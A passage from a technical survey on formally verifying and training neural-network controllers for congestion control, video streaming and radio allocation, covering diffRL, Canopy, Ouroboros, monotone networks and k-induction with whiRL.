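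The tools handle small control networks well. One set of 186 problems concerns ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs, so it is closer in size to a congestion controller than to an image classifier. When researchers first tried to verify properties of these networks, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 problems with a limit of just under two minutes per problem. The best tool solved 63% of a set of 60 image classifier problems, which were chosen to include many hard cases.

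Until 2026, the competition's file format could not express properties that involve several copies of a network, such as those of Zangooei and colleagues. The new version can, and the extended track now includes 50 monotonicity problems for ACAS Xu. α,β-CROWN scored highest on all six problem sets in that track.

### Two coupled copies of one policy

Zangooei and colleagues check their symbolic properties with a tool called diffRL. It places two copies of the policy side by side and gives x to the first and x + s to the second.

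Symbolic properties are also difficult to check for policies with a fixed list of actions. The network has one output per action, and the controller takes the action with the highest output. Solvers work best when the action is known in advance, because the property then reduces to a few linear inequalities between outputs. In a symbolic property, the action depends on x, which is not fixed.

diffRL therefore lists every pair of actions that would violate the property. For each pair (i, j), it asks a solver whether some x and s make output i the highest in the first copy and output j the highest in the second. If the solver proves every pair impossible, the property holds. If it finds an example for even one pair, the property is false. Apart from exact ties between outputs, this decomposition introduces no approximation. A property with no unsafe pairs but at least one unknown remains undecided.

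The number of queries is manageable because these policies have few actions. Pensieve chooses between six bitrates, and the experiments set the tolerance d to three levels. The paper defines a violation as a change of more than d levels, but the queries it lists also include changes of exactly d. Checking a monotonicity property therefore involves six pairs of bitrates, such as a switch from 720p to 240p video. Checking robustness involves 12 because it covers changes in both directions.

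A robustness property for a discrete policy has to tolerate some change in the chosen action. Every policy that uses more than one action has borders between the regions where it chooses different actions. Because the network's outputs vary continuously with the input, an arbitrarily small change in the input can switch the action at a border. The engineer can require only that the actions on either side be close together. Limiting how fast the outputs change does not by itself limit the jump in the action, because the action can switch even when the outputs change very little.

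Zangooei and colleagues sent the queries to Marabou, Gurobi and α,β-CROWN, with a timeout of 600 seconds per query. They extended α,β-CROWN to use the output conditions to tighten its bounds while splitting the input ranges. For their queries, this worked better than splitting on ReLUs. The paper lists a server processor but no GPU, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

### Pensieve

Zangooei and colleagues tested three properties of Pensieve. The first two are that the chosen bitrate should not fall by three or more levels when measured throughput rises slightly, or when the playback buffer is slightly fuller. The third is that small input errors should not change the bitrate by that much in either direction. The perturbation was at most 0.01. Marabou doesn't support the way Pensieve's network separates its inputs, so they used only the other two solvers.

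A network with 27,142 parameters earned almost the same reward throughout training as one with 103,174, but it produced about 45% fewer unknown verdicts on the throughput property. An engineer who expects to verify a policy therefore has good reason to try a smaller network first. Fewer unknowns mean only that the solvers reached a definite answer more often, not that the smaller policy is safer.

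The researchers also checked copies of the policy saved at intervals during training. In the larger network, violations of the throughput property became less common and the share of safe verdicts grew as training progressed. This suggests that the reward alone taught the policy much of the desired behaviour. But a few violations remained at the end, and some queries that had been safe became unsafe after more training. A proof applies to only one set of weights, so the engineer has to repeat the verification after every update.

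The solvers often succeeded on different queries. One solver found an answer while the other timed out on about 60% of the answered queries for the larger network and about 35% for the smaller one.

### CMARS

CMARS is a policy that divides radio capacity in a mobile network between groups of users with different service agreements. It receives 19 inputs, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and decides how many units of capacity one group should get. Zangooei and colleagues tested neural networks with two or three layers of 32 neurons and with 15 or 30 possible allocations. Besides robustness, they required that the allocation not rise sharply when other groups need more capacity, or fall sharply when the group's own signal gets worse.

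The most striking counterexample was a violation of robustness in the two-layer network with 30 allocations. When the mobile network had few active devices and little traffic, the policy allocated 3 units. Changing the inputs by at most 0.001, a thousandth of their range, raised the allocation to 29 units. In a busier situation, a small perturbation of another CMARS network cut the allocation from 9 units to 1. Measurement could easily introduce errors of this size, and according to the paper, an attacker could also produce them deliberately.

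This two-layer network was nevertheless among the policies with the highest share of safe queries. The share counts pairs of actions, and one unsafe pair is enough to allow a jump of 26 units. The share also does not measure how often the network would receive such inputs.

Among the networks with 15 allocations, the three-layer version had substantially more violations and more unknowns than the two-layer version. Gurobi resolved every query for the two-layer networks but timed out on some for the deeper ones. On the three-layer network with 15 allocations, Marabou found up to 30% more violations than Gurobi. α,β-CROWN resolved every query for the three-layer network with 30 allocations. In most configurations, it proved more queries safe than Marabou but found fewer violations. An engineer who relied on a single solver could therefore miss violations that another would find in the same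 ten minutes.

### Aurora

For Aurora, Zangooei and colleagues used a version of the policy retrained with ReLUs instead of the original smooth activation functions, which many verifiers do not support. Its nine inputs are Aurora's three statistics for each of the last three intervals, except that the fraction of packets acknowledged replaces the sending ratio. Its output is the mean of the action's distribution, which here is normal with standard deviation 0.5.

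Two of the properties require monotonicity, meaning that the policy should not switch from raising the rate to lowering it because more packets were acknowledged or because latency fell. The third, robustness, forbids a switch in either direction when all the inputs change slightly. The perturbation was again at most 0.01.

The researchers count a switch as a violation only if one mean is at least 0.25 and the other is at most −0.25. At those limits, if the draws are independent, the paper's formula gives a probability of about 48% that the two actions have the intended opposite signs, though the text gives about 40%. The safe verdict does not rule out every change of direction, because a change in the mean from 0.2 to −0.2 passes the check, as would one from 2 to −0.2.

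Zangooei and colleagues ran each check on the middle 70% of every input's range and again on the full range. Gurobi, Marabou and α,β-CROWN each proved all three properties on the middle 70%. On the full range, Gurobi found a counterexample to every property, while the other two solvers timed out each time. Without Gurobi, the researchers would have proved the properties on the smaller region and found no violations outside it.

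The smaller region spans 70% of each input's range, but with nine inputs it covers only 0.7^9, or about 4%, of the input space by volume. The solvers proved that this region contains no counterexamples, so every counterexample must have at least one input in the outer 30% of its range. The paper does not describe the Aurora counterexamples, so it is unclear whether they could arise on a real path. The full range includes combinations that a connection may never produce, such as latency ratios that rise while the gradients show falling latency.

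Volume is also a poor measure of how often a policy meets a given input. The lowest possible latency ratio, 1, means an empty queue, and the highest possible acknowledged fraction, also 1, means that no packets were lost. If the ranges extend to these values, cutting 15% from each end removes the states in which a connection is running well and the states to which whiRL's four requirements for Aurora apply.

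## Training a policy with the verifier's score in its reward

Canopy, a method by Yang and colleagues, runs a verifier at every training step and adds the result to the reward. If the verifier is used only after training, an engineer can train another policy when the first one fails, but the new one may fail too because the training hasn't changed.

Adding a pass/fail verdict to the reward would work poorly because it doesn't measure how badly a policy fails. Suppose the congestion window must not grow when delay is high. A policy that might enlarge it by 2 packets and one that might enlarge it by 200 would both earn 0, so the verdict wouldn't steer training toward the first. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the rewards of slightly different behaviours, and early in training nearly all of them fail, so the verdict would rarely distinguish between them.

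*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) compares a constant penalty of −2 for any property violation during training with penalties that use numerical results from the verifier, such as the distance between the policy and the property. The constant penalty performed worst, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of judging how serious a violation is from a constant penalty.

### One training step

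Canopy's score measures how much of the policy's possible output is acceptable. Take the performance property with its usual thresholds, where the window must not grow after a run of delays in [0.75, 1] and must not shrink after a run in [0, 0.25]. At each step of a simulated connection, Canopy goes through the following procedure once for each half of the property:

1. It takes the state that the policy has just observed and replaces the recent queueing delays with the interval [0.75, 1] or [0, 0.25]. Throughput, loss rate and the other inputs keep their observed values.
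2. It splits the resulting set of inputs into N pieces.
3. It pushes each piece through the network by interval bound propagation, which gives a range for the output a. Orca's formula converts this into a range for the window, and subtracting the previous window gives a range O for the change.
4. It compares O with the set Y of allowed changes.

The score D for an output range is

- 1 if O lies entirely inside Y;
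- 0 if O and Y do not overlap;
- length(O ∩ Y) / length(O) otherwise.

Yang and colleagues define D for a single output range. With several pieces, the natural extension is to average over them. The verifier's reward for the step is the mean of the scores for the two halves, and the training algorithm then maximizes the expected value of

(1 − λ) R + λ R_verifier,

where R is Orca's ordinary reward and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, this is the original training of Orca, and with λ = 1 only the property counts.

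For example, suppose the verifier finds that after high delays the window could change by between −6 and +2 packets. The window must not grow in this case, and 6 of the range's 8 units satisfy that requirement, so D = 0.75. After low delays the change lies between −1 and +1, and the window must not shrink, so D = 0.5. The mean is 0.625. If the ordinary reward is 0.6 and λ is 0.25, the total is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.625 = 0.606. If a small adjustment to the weights lowers the upper limit after high delays from +2 to +1, D for that case rises to 0.857 and the total to 0.620. A pass/fail reward would be zero before and after the adjustment.

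Canopy leaves Orca's learning algorithm unchanged, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow from an action in a given state, and shifts the policy towards actions with higher predictions. The verifier's score is a rather indirect signal for this algorithm because it depends on what the policy would do across a range of delays, not directly on the action the policy took. If the measured delay was 0.5, neither half of the property applies to that action. The critic can still learn a connection between the action and the score, since a policy that readily cuts the window at a delay of 0.5 probably does so at 0.8 as well, but this connection changes whenever the policy's weights change.

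Yang and colleagues started from a stricter problem, maximizing the ordinary reward on condition that the verifier proves the property. A known method solves such problems by repeatedly adjusting the weight on the condition and allowing random mixtures of several controllers. They simplified this by choosing one value of λ in advance and training one controller, so training can trade the property for performance. At λ = 0.25, a change that adds 0.1 to the ordinary reward raises the combined reward as long as it lowers the verifier's score by less than 0.3. They acknowledge that the method only nudges the policy towards the property and may not produce one that satisfies it on all inputs.

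According to *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023), one advantage of such a penalty over a strict condition is that it does not need a separate predictor of future violations. Algorithms that enforce strict conditions usually train one, which is hard when the measure of violation depends on the current policy.

### What the score rewards

Interval bounds contain every possible output, so D = 1 proves that every input in the piece satisfies the requirement, and D = 0 proves that every input violates it. An intermediate score proves neither. It measures the share of the output range that satisfies the requirement, which can differ greatly from the share of inputs that satisfy it. If 99% of the inputs in the example led to a change of +2 and the rest were spread down to −6, the score would still be 0.75.

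Like a pass/fail verdict, the score doesn't distinguish between output ranges that lie entirely outside the allowed set. For example, when the window must not grow, [1, 3] and [101, 103] both score 0, so improving from the second to the first doesn't raise a policy's score.

Widening a range that is entirely wrong can even raise the score. The range [1, 3] scores 0. With the same midpoint, [−1, 5] scores 1/6 and [−8, 12] scores 0.4, even though the largest possible error grows from 3 packets to 5 and then to 12. A policy can therefore increase its reward by reacting more erratically to delay. It can also do so without any change in its actual outputs, if its weights shift in a way that loosens the interval bounds.

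Averaging the two halves limits this effect. If the policy's output range is the same after low delays as after high ones, any part of the range that lowers the score on one half raises it on the other, and the mean is 0.5. The exception is a policy that never changes the window, which scores 1 on both halves. Any other policy has to respond differently to low and high delays, and broadly in the right direction, to score above 0.5. A range too wide to be informative also scores about 0.5, so a policy that scores 0 on both halves still gains from widening its ranges.

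A score based on distance would avoid both defects. For the requirement not to grow, one could subtract the upper end of the output range from the reward whenever that end is positive. The ranges [1, 3], [−1, 5] and [101, 103] would then score −3, −5 and −103, which is the right order. This score has no lower limit and could outweigh the ordinary reward, so one would have to scale it.

Another option is to estimate the share of inputs on which the policy violates the property. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes exact verification inside the training loop as infeasible, so it tests the policy on random points from the region that a property covers and uses the share of violations as a penalty. This share is closer to what the engineer cares about, but sampling can miss rare violations, so a penalty of zero doesn't prove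 that the policy satisfies the property. Canopy can compute bounds at every step because interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network.

### Certified decisions

The figures below come from experiments that Yang and colleagues published in December 2024, when the method was called C3. The abstract of the revised paper, *Canopy*, calls the scoring "quantitative certification" and gives no figures.

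During training, 256 parallel processes called actors each ran the policy on an emulated link, while a central learner updated the weights. Each link had a constant capacity between 6 and 192 megabits per second, a minimum round-trip time between 4 and 400 milliseconds, and a buffer of twice the bandwidth-delay product. The policy network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Yang and colleagues trained one controller for the performance property and another for the robustness property, so the two sets of results come from different controllers.

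The tests used 22 traces, each run five times. Eighteen were hand-built with sudden, frequent changes in capacity, and the other four were recordings, including some from commercial mobile networks. The test links therefore varied much more than the training links.

During the tests, a verifier checked the property at every step with 50 pieces instead of the 5 used in training. The researchers measured the share of pieces certified and the share of steps at which the verifier certified all 50. The table shows the ranges of both shares across trace types and buffer sizes.

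| Requirement | Pieces certified, Orca | Pieces certified, Canopy | Steps fully certified, Canopy | Ratio to Orca's certified steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth after high delays | 24–44% | 54–69% | 50–66% | 2.2–3.6 |
| No cut after low delays | 14–43% | 67–75% | 62–71% | 1.8–6.5 |

For Canopy, the share of fully certified steps is only slightly below the share of certified pieces, so the verifier probably certified either all of the pieces or very few at most steps. If every step had a mix of certified and uncertified pieces, the difference would have been much larger.

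The performance property requires both halves to hold at the same step, but these figures are for each half separately. If one half holds at 50% of steps and the other at 62%, both hold at between 12% and 50% of steps.

The robustness property requires that a 5% error in measured delay move the window by at most 1%. The verifier certified this for all pieces at 44–70% of steps for Canopy and at fewer than 5% for Orca. Orca's low rate may be partly due to loose bounds. Training with the verifier's score favours networks with tight interval bounds, and Orca's training does not, so the comparison partly measures how easy each network is to verify.

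Further training on the ordinary reward won't necessarily bring a policy closer to satisfying a property. In Orca's training curves, the verifier score fell as the ordinary reward rose. Zangooei and colleagues saw the opposite with Pensieve, which violated the throughput property less often as training went on.

### Delay and utilisation

Canopy's 95th-percentile queueing delay, the level exceeded only 5% of the time, was 7–38% lower than Orca's with shallow buffers (one bandwidth-delay product) and 29–78% lower with deep buffers (five bandwidth-delay products). Deep buffers leave more room for improvement because a queue can grow much longer before packets are lost.

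With shallow buffers, Canopy lost 18% fewer packets than Orca on the hand-built traces and 30% fewer on the recorded ones, and its link utilisation was 0.1% and 5% higher, respectively. Yang and colleagues explain that a small buffer overflows soon after delay begins to rise, so a controller has to stop growing its window early. Both controllers had trained on larger buffers, and Orca reacted too late, but Canopy's property forbids window growth at high delay on any link.

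Results were more mixed for deep buffers on the recorded traces, where Canopy's utilisation was 7.5% lower than Orca's. The property requires the window to grow or stay the same only once delay has fallen below the lower threshold. When capacity suddenly rises while a long queue is waiting, Canopy reacts only after much of the queue has drained.

Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 13–47% lower than that of Cubic, a hand-written algorithm, with shallow buffers and 57–84% lower with deep ones. Its utilisation was 2–7% higher than that of TCP Vegas, an older hand-written algorithm that responds to delay instead of loss. BBR, a hand-written algorithm that combines delay with an estimate of the available bandwidth, performed closer to Canopy. In three of the four combinations of trace type and buffer size, Canopy had 12–37% lower delay than BBR but reached 92–98% of BBR's utilisation.

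Random delay noise lowered Orca's utilisation by up to 18%, but the Canopy controller trained for robustness lost at most 2% under the same noise. This strongly supports the method, because the noise affected every step of the run, while the property constrains only one decision at a time. However, the errors were random, so the test doesn't show what happens if they always push the window in the most harmful direction.

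The researchers used the best-performing setting of λ and N for these comparisons. If they chose it using the same 22 traces, the results somewhat overstate Canopy's performance, though they also chose Orca's best checkpoint. They describe only one trained Canopy controller per property. Copies of Aurora with nearly equal rewards had learned quite different rules, so a second training run of Canopy might give noticeably different results.

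### Choosing λ and N

The main comparisons used λ = 0.25. Relative to that setting, raising λ to 0.5 reduced delay by 32% and utilisation by 8.2%, and raising it to 0.75 reduced them by 42% and 10.1%. The best setting depends on the traffic, because video calls suffer more from delay and large downloads from lost capacity.

The number of pieces N has a similar effect. With N = 1, the 95th-percentile delay was 1.88 times that with N = 5. The bounds on a single large piece are so loose that the score contains little information about the policy. With N = 10, delay was 27% lower than with N = 5, but utilisation fell again. More accurate feedback makes the property easier to learn, and a policy that follows it more closely leaves some capacity unused.

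Extra pieces also slow training down, because the verifier has to process each piece once for high delays and once for low ones.

| Training | Epochs per second |
|---|---|
| Orca | 29.6 |
| Canopy, N = 1 | 17.7 |
| Canopy, N = 5 | 6.2 |
| Canopy, N = 10 | 3.4 |

Each piece adds about 25 milliseconds to an epoch. Orca trains in rounds of 50,000 epochs. At these rates, one round takes about 28 minutes for Orca and 2 hours 14 minutes for Canopy with N = 5. This fivefold slowdown is tolerable here because it affects only training. For a property that covered many inputs at once, the number of pieces would soon make training too slow to be practical.

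### What Canopy's certificates cover

Each of Canopy's certificates covers a single decision in the neighbourhood of a single visited state, and training doesn't produce a certificate for the finished policy as a whole. An engineer about to deploy the policy knows that certificates existed for, say, 60% of the steps on the test traces, but the share could be lower on a different path.

Varying only the delays also makes some of the certified inputs unrealistic. Orca's network receives a smoothed round-trip time as well as the queueing delay, and the two normally rise together. When the queue is empty, Canopy checks the high-delay half by setting the delays to between 0.75 and 1 while leaving the smoothed round-trip time near its minimum, a combination that rarely occurs in a real connection. The certificate doesn't cover the policy's response to a real long queue, in which the round-trip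 time, throughput and loss rate would all have changed. Canopy checks that response only when a run produces such a queue.

The experiments measured lower delays, but the certificates don't guarantee them, because the property implies no limit on delay. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (2023) describes an earlier method that does certify whole episodes, by learning a model of the environment and propagating sets of states through it. Its main difficulty is that the bounds may be too loose, and tightening them makes the method harder to scale.

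### Training on counterexamples

A verifier can also help train a policy by finding inputs on which it fails. *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (Wei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) alternates between training and verification. When a network fails verification, Ouroboros adds the counterexamples to the training data with corrected outputs and trains again. The loop ends when the verifier finds no more violations, so any network it produces satisfies the property on the entire input set, which Canopy does not guarantee.

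One counterexample shows only one way the network can fail, and training may fix it but leave similar failures nearby. Ouroboros therefore collects several counterexamples from different parts of the input space and samples more points around each. Before running the verifier again, it tests the new network on old counterexamples and returns to training if the network still fails them.

Wei and colleagues applied this to five small networks for computer systems, each with 1 to 13 inputs. The table shows four of them. The simple loop adds counterexamples without these refinements.

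| Task | Accuracy, ordinary → verified | Ordinary training | Simple loop | Ouroboros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how long a program will need a block of memory | 86.0% → 87.6% | 5 s | 175 s | 25 s |
| Estimating how many rows a database query returns | 88.9% → 88.0% | 19 s | 114 s | 43 s |
| Predicting whether a storage request will be slow | 96.1% → 97.7% | 3 s | 90 s | 47 s |
| Testing whether an item belongs to a set | 99.9% → 99.5% | 1 s | over 600 s | 474 s |

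The verified networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones on normal test data. On a separate test set of counterexamples from the verification phases, the ordinary networks scored between 2% and 23%. These scores make the ordinary networks look worse than they are, since the set consists of inputs on which networks had failed, but they confirm that a network can be accurate on normal data and still have many violations. The last network has a weaker guarantee than the others, because its property only has to hold for a stated share of inputs.

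All these tasks are supervised, so a correct answer often exists for each counterexample. For a congestion controller, the verifier may find a state in which the window wrongly grows, but nobody knows what the window should have been. Ouroboros has a partial solution for such cases. If the output f(x) must stay below 10 and no correct value is available, it adds the loss

L = max(f(x) − 10, 0),

which is zero when the requirement holds and otherwise grows with the size of the violation. In Canopy's high-delay case, the equivalent would be max(W_i − W_{i−1}, 0). Yang and colleagues note that the way Ouroboros identifies where to look for counterexamples applies only to supervised learning, so adapting it to a congestion controller would take more than a new loss.

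Finding counterexamples doesn't require a verifier either. *SpecRepair* (2021) finds them with a general optimization method, retrains the network with a penalty for each, and typically calls the verifier only once, at the end. The choice of counterexample may matter too. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a verifier may return a mild violation if it stops at the first counterexample. For ReLU networks, mixed-integer programming can find the worst violation.

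Another variant translates a whole logical formula into a loss. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow et al., 2025) combines such translations with box-shaped input sets. In a common scheme called DL2, the condition a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b), and "A and B" becomes the sum of the losses for A and B. Training follows the gradient to search for an input with a high loss, then adjusts the network to reduce that loss.

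*Machine Learning with Verifiable Guarantees* (Flinkow and Monahan, 2026) reports that such training makes networks satisfy their constraints much more often but does not provide strong formal guarantees. In one case study, a network controls a gliding drone and must pitch it up when the drone is just above its intended path and descending fast. Training with DL2 raised one measure of constraint satisfaction from 0% to 100% and the other from 0% to 95%, but the network's root-mean-square error more than tripled.

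They trace the lack of guarantees partly to the loss. Once a ≤ b holds at an input, max(0, a − b) is flat there, so the gradient no longer leads towards inputs where the constraint fails. They instead use a smooth function that always has a small slope. In early results on a network that recognizes the faces of a die, where the constraint was never to predict two opposite faces together, a verifier could prove the constraint for 91% of test inputs at the largest perturbation, compared with 1.5% for DL2. Accuracy, however, fell from 82.6% to 78.9%. Canopy's score is also flat once the output range fits inside the allowed set, but at that point the bounds already prove the requirement for the whole piece.

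### Training on the bounds

An engineer can also put the verifier's bound directly into the loss. Computing an interval bound involves only additions, multiplications and ReLUs, so the training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects the bound.

Take again the toy controller a = 0.1 − h₁ + h₂, which had to satisfy a ≤ −0.2075 when both delays were between 0.75 and 1. Interval arithmetic gave 0.5 as the lowest value of h₁ and 0.25 as the highest value of h₂. With w as the weight on h₂, currently 1, the upper bound on the output is

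0.1 − 0.5 + 0.25w = −0.15.

This misses the target by 0.0575. The derivative of the bound with respect to w is 0.25, so lowering w lowers the bound. At w = 0.77 the bound is exactly −0.2075, so interval arithmetic can now prove the property.

The controller already satisfied the property before the change. Training altered it only because the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove this, and the alteration also affects states that the property does not cover. If the latest delays are x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, the output falls from 0.9 to 0.716, which shrinks the window from about 3.5 to 2.7 times Cubic's. Tighter bounds avoid some of this distortion but take longer to compute at each step.

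A bound loss gives much more specific guidance than Canopy's reward. Canopy reduces the bounds to one number per step, and the learning algorithm must work out which changes would raise it. The gradient of a bound loss gives the direction in which to change every weight. Throughput and delay require reinforcement learning because they depend on a link whose response nobody can differentiate. But the range of permitted windows depends only on the neural network and on quantities the sender knows, so in principle an engineer could train on Canopy's property by gradient and keep reinforcement learning for the ordinary reward.

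More specific guidance does not always produce a verified network. Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches on a learned index, a network that predicts where a record lies in a sorted database from its key. They trained the same four-layer network on 145,000 keys, first by adding counterexamples and then by adding a loss on the bounds. The counterexample method produced a verified network in 4 hours, while the bound loss had not produced one when they stopped it after 24 hours. The task favours counterexamples because the network has only one input and every key has a known correct position. It also requires full compliance, whereas a bound loss that made a controller mostly compliant might still be useful.

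The training tool ART splits the input space during training so that its bounds can give full proofs. It divides the regions where verification is hardest, which tightens the bounds there. Its developers used it to enforce safety properties on ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and report little loss of accuracy. Canopy uses the same pieces at every step, but Yang and colleagues suggest that future versions could concentrate on the pieces most likely to cause problems.

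### Monotone networks

Some properties can be built into the network so that no choice of weights can violate them. Monotonicity is the standard example. Each layer computes weighted sums and applies an activation function, such as the ReLU, that never falls as its input rises. If no weight is negative, raising an input therefore can't lower the output. To make the output fall as the delay rises, one feeds in the negative of the delay. Inputs whose effect needs no fixed direction, such as the time since the last report, can have weights of either sign in the first layer, as long as all weights in later layers are non-negative.

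This guarantee still holds after retraining, unlike a certificate from a verifier. It also greatly reduces the computation needed to check other properties. Suppose a congestion controller's output never rises when a recent delay rises. Then among all histories with delays between 0.75 and 1, the output is highest when every delay is 0.75. If the window doesn't grow on that input, it doesn't grow on any of those histories. One run of the network is therefore enough to check the high-delay half of Canopy's property for the observed values of the other inputs, and a run with every delay at 0.25 checks the low-delay half. Neither check over-approximates the output or splits the input range into pieces.

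Monotonicity alone does not imply Canopy's property, so training still has to bring the output to the right level at those two points.

The restriction on weights makes the network somewhat less flexible. With ReLUs and no negative weights after the first layer, the output is a convex function of the inputs, so it can curve upwards but cannot level off after rising. Such a network could not learn to raise the window steadily as delay falls and then hold it at a maximum. Replacing the ReLUs with an S-shaped activation function removes this limit.

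Wei and colleagues do not restrict the network's architecture, and they verify monotonicity afterwards. Their verifier bounds the gradient of the output with respect to the chosen input. If the lower bound is at least zero throughout a region, the output never falls there as that input increases. If the bounds have opposite signs, the verifier splits the region, and it rejects the network when the pieces become too small. The monotonicity property for the storage network in the table is that a longer queue of requests must never lead it to predict a faster response. The network's accuracy rose from 96.1% to 97.7%, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the property because it matches how storage devices behave.

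Requiring monotonicity in a direction that is wrong in some states would have the opposite effect. In congestion control, it is reasonable to require that more loss never raises the sending rate, but the right requirement for delay is less clear because a good controller may react to the trend in delay as well as its level. If the latest delay is 0.4, a previous delay of 0.8 means the queue is draining, while a previous delay of 0.1 means it is building up. A larger window may be better in the first case, even though the earlier delay was higher. A network whose window can never increase with any past delay cannot do this. An engineer could require monotonicity only in the latest delay, but then a single run of the network would no longer cover every delay history.

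## Proving properties of the policy and the network together over time

A proof about a whole run needs a rule for what the policy may observe after each decision. In a transition system, this rule is the relation T(x, x′), which holds if state x′ can follow state x.

Engineers can rarely describe the network's response exactly, so Eliyahu and colleagues let T over-approximate it. Proofs remain valid, but counterexamples may be spurious.

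### Four ways to reason about a run

A toy loop is enough to compare the main methods. Let x be the queueing delay in milliseconds at each decision. The policy aims for 10 milliseconds and changes the delay by u(x) = 5 − x/2, which removes half the distance to the target. Other traffic adds a disturbance d between −1 and 1, so

x′ = x + u(x) + d.

The run starts with a delay between 8 and 12 milliseconds, and the delay must never exceed 20.

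Bounded model checking unrolls the loop for k states. The verifier makes k copies of the policy and looks for a solution to

I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(x_{k−1}, x_k) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(x_k)),

where I marks initial states and B marks bad ones. A solution is a run that violates the requirement. If there is none, the requirement holds for the first k states, but the next one could still be bad. The toy loop has no violation at any k, so this search could continue for ever without proving the requirement. It also becomes expensive, because k copies of a network with n ReLUs have up to 2^(kn) combinations of modes.

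k-induction can prove a requirement for runs of any length. For a safety property, the verifier checks the first k states as before, then asks whether any k consecutive acceptable states, reachable or not, can lead to a bad one. If they cannot, no run ever reaches a bad state. The toy loop needs only k = 1, because a delay of at most 20 leads to a delay of at most 20/2 + 5 + 1 = 16.

For a liveness property, the verifier checks whether k consecutive states can all fail to be good. Suppose the toy loop may start at any delay up to 30 milliseconds and must eventually reach 13 or less. The slowest descent is 30, 21, 16.5, 14.25, 13.125, 12.56. Five consecutive states can be above 13 but six cannot, so the proof succeeds at k = 6 and also shows that the loop reaches 13 or less within five decisions. Even when a property is true, k-induction can fail to prove it if the k states start somewhere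 that no run reaches, and the verifier then has to try a larger k.

An invariant set contains every initial state and has no transition leading out of it. In the toy loop, the range from 8 to 12 is invariant: a delay of 8 leads to a delay between 8 and 10, and a delay of 12 to one between 10 and 12. One step is therefore enough to prove the safety requirement for all time. The hard part is finding the set, a problem that Amir and colleagues describe as undecidable in general. (Barrier functions, from control theory, describe such sets by an inequality.)

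Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every possible next state, then repeats the calculation from that set. Any over-approximation carries into the next step. If interval arithmetic treats x and u(x) as independent, the toy loop's range grows from [8, 12] to [6, 14] and then [3, 17], and its upper limit reaches 21.5 after the third step. The analysis fails to prove the requirement, even though the true delay never leaves [8, 12].

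Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vancomycert* that this compounding error prevents reachability tools such as NNV and Verisig 2.0 from giving guarantees for unlimited time. That is often true in practice, but not when a computed set fits inside an earlier one, because the sets computed so far then contain every later state as well.

### Aurora over several decisions

The first version of whiRL applied bounded model checking to Aurora. Each state contains three statistics for each of the last ten intervals. After each decision, the oldest interval drops out, the other nine move back one place and a new one enters. T requires consecutive states to agree on the nine intervals they share, so five consecutive states contain 42 free numbers instead of 150.

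Searching for a repeating loop narrows the choice further. If the loop has two states, the history must alternate between two sets of statistics, which leaves only six free numbers.

Apart from this overlap, T models very little of the network. It has no link capacity or queue from which to calculate the latency and loss that follow a change of rate. The proofs therefore hold on any path, but only while the conditions in the requirement persist. Every state counts as initial, because a controller may face any conditions after the route changes or other traffic arrives.

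The table shows each whiRL version's results for the four requirements from the earlier section. "Excellent" means almost no delay and no loss. "Heavy loss" means that at least half the packets are lost while delay stays near its minimum.

| Requirement | whiRL, first version | whiRL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Excellent: the rate eventually changes | no counterexample up to k = 10 | follows from requirement 2 |
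| 2. Excellent: the rate eventually rises | false, counterexample at k = 2 | proved with k = 2 |
| 3. Heavy loss: every decision lowers the rate | false, counterexample at k = 1 | no new proof |
| 4. Heavy loss: the rate eventually falls | no counterexample up to k = 8 | proved with k = 5 |

In the counterexample to requirement 2, Aurora kept cutting its rate under excellent conditions until it reached the minimum, and then stayed there. In the counterexample to requirement 3, it left the rate unchanged despite high and fluctuating loss.

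Requirement 4 shows the advantage of k-induction. The first version of whiRL took seconds up to k = 3, took hours at k = 7 and 8, and hit its 24-hour limit at k = 9, and it ruled out only short loops. whiRL 2.0 took about four and a half hours to prove that Aurora lowers its rate at least once in every five consecutive decisions while the heavy loss lasts, though the reduction may be tiny. This proof rules out loops of every length, as well as endless runs that never repeat a state.

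The two results for requirement 2 contradict each other if they concern the same network and the same constants. The first version found a run in which the rate never rises, and any two consecutive states of that run would also solve the query that whiRL 2.0 reported as unsolvable. Neither paper explains the difference. Eliyahu and colleagues retrained Aurora with ReLUs, and Amir and colleagues may have used different weights. The later paper also doesn't give the value of ε, the tolerance for "excellent", in this proof. Until someone reruns both queries on the same weights, the safest reading is that one version of Aurora has the property and another does not.

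whiRL 2.0 also offers what it calls invariant inference. For example, it fixes excellent conditions and uses a binary search to find how deeply the policy might cut its rate. Each query asks the verifier whether a cut of a given size is possible, and the search narrows the gap between possible and impossible cuts to a chosen precision within seconds. A second search finds the loss level above which the policy always slows down. These are useful bounds, but they concern single decisions. With every state counted as initial, Aurora's transition system has no invariant set smaller than the whole state space.

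### Video streaming and job scheduling

For Pensieve, the transition relation shifts the download history, reduces the number of remaining video segments by one and records the bitrate just chosen. The run starts after the first segment has been downloaded at the second-lowest bitrate.

Eliyahu and colleagues first required that Pensieve not stream a whole video at the lowest bitrate when every download is fast. whiRL found violations for every k from 2 to 8, which correspond to videos of 12 to 36 seconds. The second requirement was that Pensieve eventually choose the lowest bitrate when downloads are slow and the playback buffer is almost empty. whiRL found no violation of this requirement over the same lengths. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the reward penalizes interruptions heavily and gives too little incentive to use spare bandwidth.

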